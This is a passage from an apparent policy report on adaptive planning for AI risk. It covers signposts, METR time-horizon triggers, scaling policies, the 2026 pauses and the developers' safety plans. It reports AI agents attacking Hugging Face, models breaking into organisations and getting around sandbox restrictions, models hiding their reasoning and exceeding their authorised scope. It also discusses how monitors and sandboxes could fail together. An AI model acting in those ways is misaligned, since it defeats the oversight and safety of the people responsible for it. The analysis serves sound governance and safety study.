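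The method also has no record of success, because it is recent and the decisions it supports play out over decades. Studies so far have examined how decision-makers use and regard the tools, not whether the tools improved long-term results.

### The case for rough probabilities

The philosopher John Broome recommends the simpler approach of sticking with expected value. In *Climate Matters* (2012), which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, he accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle all the probabilities. But he thinks expected value has strong foundations, so his advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values".

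There are good reasons to accept this. Suppose the group learns that the hostile scenario has only a 1% chance, the cooperative one 79% and a stall still 20%. The treaty's expected value rises to about 79, compared with about 62 for capacity, and most people would now seek the treaty. But with the original three options, maximin, minimax regret and a pass mark of 35 would still lead the group to build capacity, because none of them uses probabilities. A pass mark of 35 also makes no distinction between scores of 34 and 0, since both fail.

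Expected value can also account for doubt about a probability. A member who can't decide whether the chance of cooperation is 30% or 50% can use 40% and build capacity. So people can get some of the caution they want from a robust rule by admitting how rough their first estimate was.

The objection is that the strategy that looks best on someone's best guess can be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. The treaty's expected value, for example, falls to 12 if cooperation has no chance. Officials under pressure to produce a number may also forget how little evidence supports it, as with Britain's estimate of 200 deaths from a new disease. Members of a coalition also have to agree on whose guess to use.

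For one person willing to take responsibility for the guess, Broome's advice seems better than any rule that ignores probabilities. A coalition whose members disagree could fix a minimum acceptable score for catastrophe before seeing the scores, then find the probability at which its preferred strategy stops being best. It can also compare the results of several rules, as one pilot study did when rating government capabilities. If the rules favour different strategies, improving the options may help the group more than arguing about the rules. In the invented example, setting aside money for security raised the treaty's worst score from 5 to 30 and also raised its expected value.

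## Setting signposts and conditional commitments

A strategy that suits a group this year may not suit it next year, so the group also needs an adaptive plan for changing course. Each entry in the plan has a signpost, a trigger (the value of the signpost at which action is due), an action that is ready to start, and a named person who must start it. People can watch a trend for years and keep arguing about whether it matters yet if they haven't agreed on a trigger. The plan names a person because everyone may otherwise assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

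Here are some invented entries for an independent laboratory that tests frontier models.

| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to new models | A developer releases a model without the agreed four weeks of testing | Invoke the access contract and publish the refusal | Head of testing |
| Value of donors' shares | A 40% fall that lasts 30 days | Stop hiring and draw on the cash reserve | Finance director |
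| US-China talks on AI | Two cancelled meetings in a row | Send the prepared accident protocol to both governments | Head of policy |
| Length of tasks AI can complete | 20 hours, at a 50% success rate | Start building a secure test site | Director |

The people in the last column need the authority to act. If the finance director has to wait for a quarterly board meeting, the action may come three months after the trigger.

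### The Dutch flood programme

The best-developed version of this approach comes from water management. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* introduced the method it is named after and illustrated it with a plan for the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands. Planners identify the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, which they call its tipping point. They then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive, and map the measures that could follow.

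Planners find the last safe moment for a decision by subtracting the time needed to prepare and build the next measure from the time left before the tipping point. Suppose a dike can cope with another 30 centimetres of sea-level rise, and a new barrier takes 12 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, the government has 18 years to decide, but only three if the rate doubles.

The Dutch government's Delta Programme uses this method. Its near-term measures include higher dikes, wider rivers and a larger channel to carry fresh water past Gouda. If salt water moves further inland, the government can enlarge the channel again, build another intake upstream, or accept saltier water and change how people use the land.

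Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe how the programme chose its signposts. A "Signal Group" of ten experts watches for changes that might require a new decision. It tracks the global average sea level as well as the level on the Dutch coast, because the global figure has less noise and should show a change sooner. Storm-surge barriers rarely close, so the programme can also count the more frequent alarms that precede closures.

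A good signpost must be measurable, appear early enough to act on, and rarely give false alarms or miss real changes. It must also convince decision-makers and fit into decisions they already make. These aims can conflict. In planning for sea-level rise, for example, politicians find flood damage more persuasive than a rise in the global average sea level, but flood damage appears later and depends on many other factors.

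The response can also start small. When the Signal Group gave an early warning that sea-level rise might accelerate, the programme commissioned research but did not change its construction plans. Some participants doubted that they needed a signal system, since the programme already updated its plans every six years. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* addresses the programme's more practical problem of deciding who should monitor what, when and for whom.

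Haasnoot and colleagues described the full system before the Dutch had used it, so their account explains the design but can't show that it worked. AI planners also have a harder job than planners who monitor the sea, because a developer can train a model to do well on a test used as a signpost.

### RAND's two triggers for AI

Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest that planners revise any assumption based on long timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They would tie security measures to what models can do, but let employment policy respond to changes in the labour market.

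"More than half of AI research" could mean several things. If it means code, Claude's share at Anthropic was already well past half in May 2026. If it means tasks that agents finish alone, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests the company is close to half. In October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At that pace, the share would pass 50% by December. But they completed only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people were still central to the research.

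The average also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. Anyone who adopts this trigger should therefore name the measure, the kinds of task it covers and the organisation that will publish the figure.

### Working out when to start

For the trigger about software projects, planners can use METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI has a 50% success rate. Suppose a safeguard takes L = 12 months to build and must be ready when the horizon reaches H = 160 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every D months, the trigger is a horizon of H ÷ 2^(L/D) hours.

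If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double three times during the 12 months it takes to build the safeguard, so work must start when the horizon reaches 20 hours (160 ÷ 8). With the seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), work must start at about 49 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 20 hours |
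| 131 days | 2.8 | 23 hours |
| 165 days | 2.2 | 35 hours |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 49 hours |

Both middle rows describe models released since 2023. METR (2026) got 165 days with its old tasks and test software, and 131 days after replacing them. That change alone moves the trigger by about 12 hours.

Overestimating the doubling time is worse than underestimating it. If the group waits for 49 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, it has seven months left and finishes the safeguard five months late. If it starts at 20 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, it finishes nine months early and pays to maintain the safeguard before anyone needs it.

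Planners also have to allow for delays before the work starts. If it takes two months to publish a measurement and approve funding, the four-month trigger falls from 20 hours to about 14. Developers may also use a model internally long before outsiders can test it.

### The limits of METR's measurements

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using, so triggers of 20 and 49 hours are both too high to measure reliably. METR added the warning in May 2026, when it reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the true figure was 16 and the horizon doubled every four months, frontier models would have reached the 20-hour trigger about six weeks later, and no one could have confirmed it.

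METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. This should help with the 16-hour limit, but the longer times are estimates. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

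The trend in time horizons is easier to measure than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off, so a measured 20 hours could mean anything from 9 to 46 hours. With a four-month doubling time, a group that started at a measured 20 hours would have between 7 and 17 months before it needed the safeguard.

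Even a reliable doubling time may be a poor guide to the future. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Models could therefore pass through that range quickly, and a trend that includes it may make later doublings look easier than they are.

It also matters whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's ability to do real research inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's figures support his view of the level of that ability, since its agents still failed at more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for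 an employee. METR's horizon is probably a better signpost for hacking, where success is often easy to check, than for the automation of research.

A group can cope with an unreliable range by setting an earlier trigger for cheap steps. When the horizon reaches 10 hours, it could design the safeguard, hire a manager and apply for permits, and leave most of the spending until later. That would give it 16 months before the 160-hour mark if the horizon doubles every four months, or 28 months if it doubles every seven.

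Mythos Preview passed 10 hours in the spring, so a group writing its plan in December 2026 should start work on the safeguard at once. If the four-month doubling continues from 16 hours, models will reach 160 hours around May 2027, and a safeguard that takes a year will be about seven months late. The group would need a quicker temporary measure, such as restricting who can use the most capable models.

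### From the first scaling policies to Anthropic's version 3.0

A conditional commitment is a promise to follow an adaptive plan. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, which sorted models into safety levels and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. The company promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they would set themselves.

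Even before 2026, some of these policies let developers relax their commitments in response to competitors. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without those safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in 2025.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", with goals for its safeguards, and regular "Risk Reports" on its models.

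Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep one-sided promises while competitors raced ahead. The company also said its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest security without government help.

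Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, so an exemption for close competition removes most of the promise's value. No developer led by even two months on Epoch's index in September. Chris Painter of METR also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

A company that stopped alone in 2026 would have lost its position within months, and its rivals might have learned nothing from its example. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Its original pledge depended on them adopting equally strict policies, and many adopted weaker ones. The pledge also depended on governments turning the promises into law before the hardest decisions arrived, and no American law yet requires all developers to pause under the same conditions. Anthropic could have listed both assumptions in 2023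 and set a signpost for each, such as a date by which two rivals had to make an equivalent promise.

### A threshold that may already have passed

A later version of the policy, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research, rather than more computing power, is plausibly the cause.

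The estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was very close to that number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives it as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

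An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether progress has doubled. The baselines differ too, since AI may already have been helping Anthropic's researchers in the period METR used for comparison. The estimate has also changed quickly. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that only six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

Other signposts would give very different readings. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's overall progress had only doubled. Employees may overstate their gains, and work that people can't speed up may limit overall progress.

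Outsiders also have trouble checking, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

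Still, the newer system of published reports has produced some outside scrutiny. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public learns more when a developer shows outsiders enough to reach a conclusion like this than when it only announces its own. It would be better still if the outsiders' conclusion could trigger the action the developer has prepared.

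### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work within six months after the news site Transformer published an article on version 3.0 headlined *The end of voluntary pauses*.

| Company and month | What it paused | What came before | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training its latest models for release by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
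| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of such training | The same attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | Probably nine weeks at most |

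OpenAI set no date for ending the September pause, and said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause could have lasted at most nine weeks, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in late November. Accounts of the cause differ. OpenAI described an agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

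Incidents set off these pauses, and neither company attributed them to a model crossing a numerical threshold. The closest thing to a written trigger was the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which led to tighter controls on GPT-6 Astra but did not prevent its release. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on the model except where that work met stricter controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and began releasing it two days later, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

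The pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because both companies stopped work without waiting for a rival to do the same. But pausing for a few weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt Anthropic had once promised, and both companies were under public pressure at the time. An incident is also a poor trigger for responding to the most serious dangers, because the harm comes before the response.

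OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Its successor came out about two months later, and thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found "mission creep" common in that model too. This is one commentator's impression, but outsiders have no agreed standard to check it against. A commitment to pause should therefore state what a developer must show before it restarts and who judges the evidence.

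### The coordination gap

A developer can follow its own policy perfectly and still be unprepared for a failure elsewhere in the industry. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. The main developers have policies with clear triggers for their own models, named decision-makers and required documents. But they plan for each hazard separately and mostly assume that prevention will work.

Some failures would not fit these policies. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, and nobody would know how serious the danger was. Hackers might disrupt a laboratory's computers and disable its protections against dangerous germs. In either case, cloud providers, governments and rival developers would have to act together, perhaps without having discussed it before.

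Companies have little reason to fix this on their own. Everyone benefits from a better response, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby pays for it. Vague policies also leave managers room to bargain with regulators. And uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments on climate cooperation, players invested far less in avoiding a disaster when they did not know what threshold would trigger it, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

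Countries prepare for joint responses in other dangerous fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to agree on terms in an emergency. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for AI. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and use drills and real incidents to improve the scenarios. The authority could keep sensitive plans confidential.

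Governments could discourage empty promises by giving companies with good plans lighter regulation or better access to public contracts and computing power. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

Such a registry could have shortened the search for the source of the attack on Hugging Face, though it would not have prevented the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If developers had already filed plans for an attack by an unknown AI agent, each might have agreed to check its own systems within a day.

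The registry could also address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. A company that would lose too much by pausing alone could file a promise to pause if two named rivals also paused, and the authority could tell all three when their promises matched. Each might wait for the others, so the promises would need a common trigger and a deadline.

Nobody has tested the proposal. AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear accidents, and false alarms could lead companies to ignore the system. Offering lighter regulation for good plans could also reward companies for writing well rather than for being able to respond. Mengesha accepts that the registry could not guarantee anything without strong institutions to enforce it, but argues that sharing plans would still be better than improvising. Developers and cloud providers could start without a new law by running one drill on an escaped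 model and comparing what each would do in the first 24 hours.

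## What AI developers' published plans assume

A developer that joined drills on escaped models would still need a plan for its own models. The leading companies have published several plans, which had to rely on guesses about how fast AI would progress, what rivals would do and who would make the rules. For each plan, we can ask what it assumes, which assumptions it states, what happens if one is wrong, and who can decide to change the plan.

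### Google DeepMind's four assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It states four assumptions and explains how each one shaped the plan.

Google's published safety plan first assumes that nothing in the current approach to AI limits it to human ability. People will struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so Google plans to use AI to help. Second, Google finds it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, although it is very unsure about the timing. It therefore favours safeguards that engineers can quickly add to today's training methods, since stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time. Third, AI that does research might speed up its own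 development so much that people have little time to notice problems, and Google may then have to give AI more of the safety work. Finally, the plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability won't jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The first three assumptions are mostly precautions. If AI never passes human level, or takes until 2045 to reach it, Google will have prepared too much or too early. The plan depends on continuity, because Google relies on testing its methods on each generation of models before a much stronger one arrives. Shah and colleagues accept that if AI went from chatbots to replacing all human work in one step, they would very likely have failed to foresee a major problem.

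Continuity also gives less protection than it seems to, because Google defines it by inputs rather than time. Suppose Google needs a month to test a model, and a new generation arrives every three months. If automated research made progress 12 times as fast, a new generation would arrive about every week. Progress would still be continuous, but the testers would fall behind. Google could hand the testing to AI, but it would then have to trust AI systems it had not finished testing.

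Shah and colleagues say technical work is only half of what is needed, and want wider agreement on standards so that competition does not weaken safety. However, they leave out "structural" risks, which arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. An arms race between governments would probably be one example. They explain that addressing such risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create. Google may have plans for structural risks elsewhere, but this paper does not include any.

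When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's own committees, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve the response, according to the company policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

### Eight conditions and two lines of defence

One critic, who calls Google's plan the best from any frontier developer, argues that it works only if eight conditions all hold. Such a plan may be unlikely to succeed even if each condition is likely to hold. The critic wants "breadth-first" plans, in which each action depends on a different condition, so that some still work when others fail.

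Listing eight conditions makes the plan look more fragile than it is, because one of them can be met in any of three ways. Google might use AI to help align later AI systems. According to the critic, this can work if people manage to align the assisting AI, if they can easily spot that it is misaligned, or if it does not need to be aligned at all. If each alternative had only a 50% chance of being true, and they were independent, at least one would be true 87.5% of the time.

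The conditions are also not independent. If research sped up sharply, Google would have less time for testing and would rely more on AI overseers, and an error in those overseers could spread to every model they helped train. Several conditions would then fail from one cause, so multiplying their probabilities would not give the plan's chance of working.

Google plans two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. The second, in case the training fails, is to treat the finished model as an "untrusted insider", with limited access and constant monitoring. Both could fail for the same reason, since a model that fooled its overseers during training might also fool its monitors later. Suppose each line has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both lines fail 4% of the time. If a model that gets past the first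 line has a 60% chance of getting past the second, both fail 12% of the time, which is still less than the 20% for a single line.

To limit misuse, Google trains models to refuse harmful requests, monitors for suspicious use and can restrict dangerous abilities to approved users. These measures mostly depend on the model staying on Google's computers, because a thief could remove them from a stolen copy. Societal readiness, as Shah and colleagues call it, is probably the most independent backup. One example is using AI to quickly repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, which would help even if the attacker were using another company's model.

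### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, assumes that nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so it plans for three cases. In the optimistic case, existing training techniques are almost good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption to jobs and the balance of power between countries. In the intermediate case, a catastrophe is plausible, but a great deal of scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build it.

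Anthropic's work matters most in the intermediate case. In the pessimistic case, its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and to warn the world's institutions. Few companies write down what they would do if their central hope proved false. Anthropic also accepted that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should act as if the pessimistic case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. But it did not name a test result that would settle the question, so its plan lacked the trigger for action that an adaptive plan needs.

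Sam Bowman, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more detailed account in *The Checklist* (2024), his personal view of what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to get done. He divides the work into three periods: before AI can replace a person in any remote job, once it can, and after it becomes broadly superhuman. He assumes that AI capable of replacing remote workers is possible, will probably arrive this decade, and will arrive in a business and political climate not wildly different from 2024's. In his plan, AI then does much of the remaining safety research. He expects that by the last period governments will be so involved that Anthropic will no longer make most of the major decisions.

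The plan therefore depends on fairly stable politics early on and capable governments later. One critic complained that nobody could judge whether the world Bowman hoped to hand over would be acceptable, because he had not described it. The critic preferred a delay of several years between AI that matches top human experts and AI far beyond that level, and suggested using AI labour to make international agreements easier to verify.

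They also disagreed about when a developer needs its best security. Until models become broadly superhuman, Bowman would accept protection that the most sophisticated state hackers might still defeat. The critic thought the strongest protection was necessary much sooner, once AI made people working on AI software more than five times as productive, because the model would then be a very attractive target for theft. By their own estimates, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model were well past that point in 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The company is clearly looking for them, but finding so many also suggests the critic was right to worry.

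In Bowman's account, Anthropic's board has the final say on releasing new frontier models. *All the lab's AI safety plans* adds that the company escalates high-risk cases to the board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The critic doubted that either would be a real check, because directors without strong views on AI safety would probably defer to management.

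Anthropic's leaders have since described progress with more confidence. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei, the chief executive, describing a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's capabilities behind the swings in public opinion. Amodei also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If he is right, much less time remains for Bowman's first period than a plan written for "this decade" might suggest.

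### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI's plan, like Google's, relies on AI improving without sudden jumps. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a single sudden event, but now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. It planned to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

Learning from released products was not enough in July 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and sets its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model runs. It also monitors frontier models in most settings, including whenever employees use them with tools. Engineers rely mainly on the sandbox and the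 monitors during training, when they are least sure of a model's intentions. The model's alignment matters more once people outside the research environment use it.

OpenAI calls this defence in depth, but some of the layers can fail together. Monitoring works only if the model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing, a condition OpenAI acknowledges and measures. Some unreleased models have reportedly shown signs of hiding their reasoning. If a model in training learned to hide its reasoning well, the company would depend heavily on the sandbox, which failed in July.

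OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers in aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star", because AI develops unexpected behaviour at each new level of ability.

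The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should stop rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that lost marks for admitting to bad behaviour might learn to leave the admission out. Shah and colleagues give a similar warning about training models on what their monitors find. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could meet them and still need a separate case for internal use or public release.

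IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior people, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. The veto is a strong rule because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run, but all the reviewers it names work for OpenAI. According to The Decoder's 2025 article *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, under the company's broader Preparedness Framework an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee those decisions.

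Such checks need staff who are willing to raise concerns. By early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who warned in an open letter that the company must preserve the ability to monitor its models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's reply that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, its remaining researchers may be slower to object.

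OpenAI intends to update its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, as legal requirements change. If a government repealed one of those duties, this framework would not commit OpenAI to keeping it. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and those would not depend on the law in the same way. The company has also asked for international standards for open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

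Competition could still cause problems even if all of this works as intended. thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if alignment is solved, people will be pushed to give AI more and more authority, because anyone who keeps a person in the loop will fall behind. A safety case for one training run can't do much about that pressure.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the real dangers from the weak models of the time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable swarm of agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm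 could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's first step is for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. A company can do this alone, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Anthropic's commitment on 12 September. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be difficult to check.

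Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead over China. Suppose that lead is four months, as measured on Epoch's index. If American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead disappears after eight months, and the slowdown has gained only four months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would gain no more time. Gaining an extra year would therefore require a larger lead or slower progress in China.

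The real lead is probably longer, and Chinese companies might slow down too if they rely on copying American models. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales and better protection against copying, both of which could lengthen the lead. So the plan depends on export controls working, and on China not responding to them by taking more risks.

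Other developers agreed within days. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents inside the companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. The plan's last step depends on the US and Chinese governments, both of which disliked the idea.

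### What the companies did next

Anthropic has gone furthest on the first step. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need permission to publish. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes the commitment but finds that companies have not delivered fully employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors on 9 October.

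For the second step, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. For the third, neither the US-China talks nor the planned incident channel limits how fast anyone develops AI.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in ability before using the new model to improve its successors, and that officials could block training or release if a model's safety did not match its abilities. Diario TI notes that Amodei gave no values for the ability thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

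Anthropic is already trying a weaker version. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. Small-scale research continues, so the delay will set the company's progress back by less than six weeks. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and accepts that the public can't rely on companies to regulate themselves.

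Amodei still rejects a pause and believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This resembles the pessimistic case Anthropic described in 2023, but at that time the company promised to assume the worst might be true until it had evidence against it, whereas now it seems to need evidence before it stops. thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe AI is possible nor how he would discover that he was wrong.

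OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can reliably monitor the model. OpenAI cited the cost of its own September pause as a reason for common rules.

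OpenAI's proposal would set the limits partly by perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes serious weaknesses in this approach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below the limit while its models became much more capable. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

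### The plans side by side

None of these companies claims it can handle the danger alone. Google wants shared standards, OpenAI does not want to pause without knowing what its rivals are doing, and Amodei wants a law. By early December, Congress had not passed such a law and the standards body was still a plan. Companies can still adopt their own safeguards, but a plan to slow the whole industry can't go ahead without a law or shared standards. Amodei's June essay is mainly about US policy, so his hopes for binding rules depend heavily on the government that has changed its approach most abruptly.

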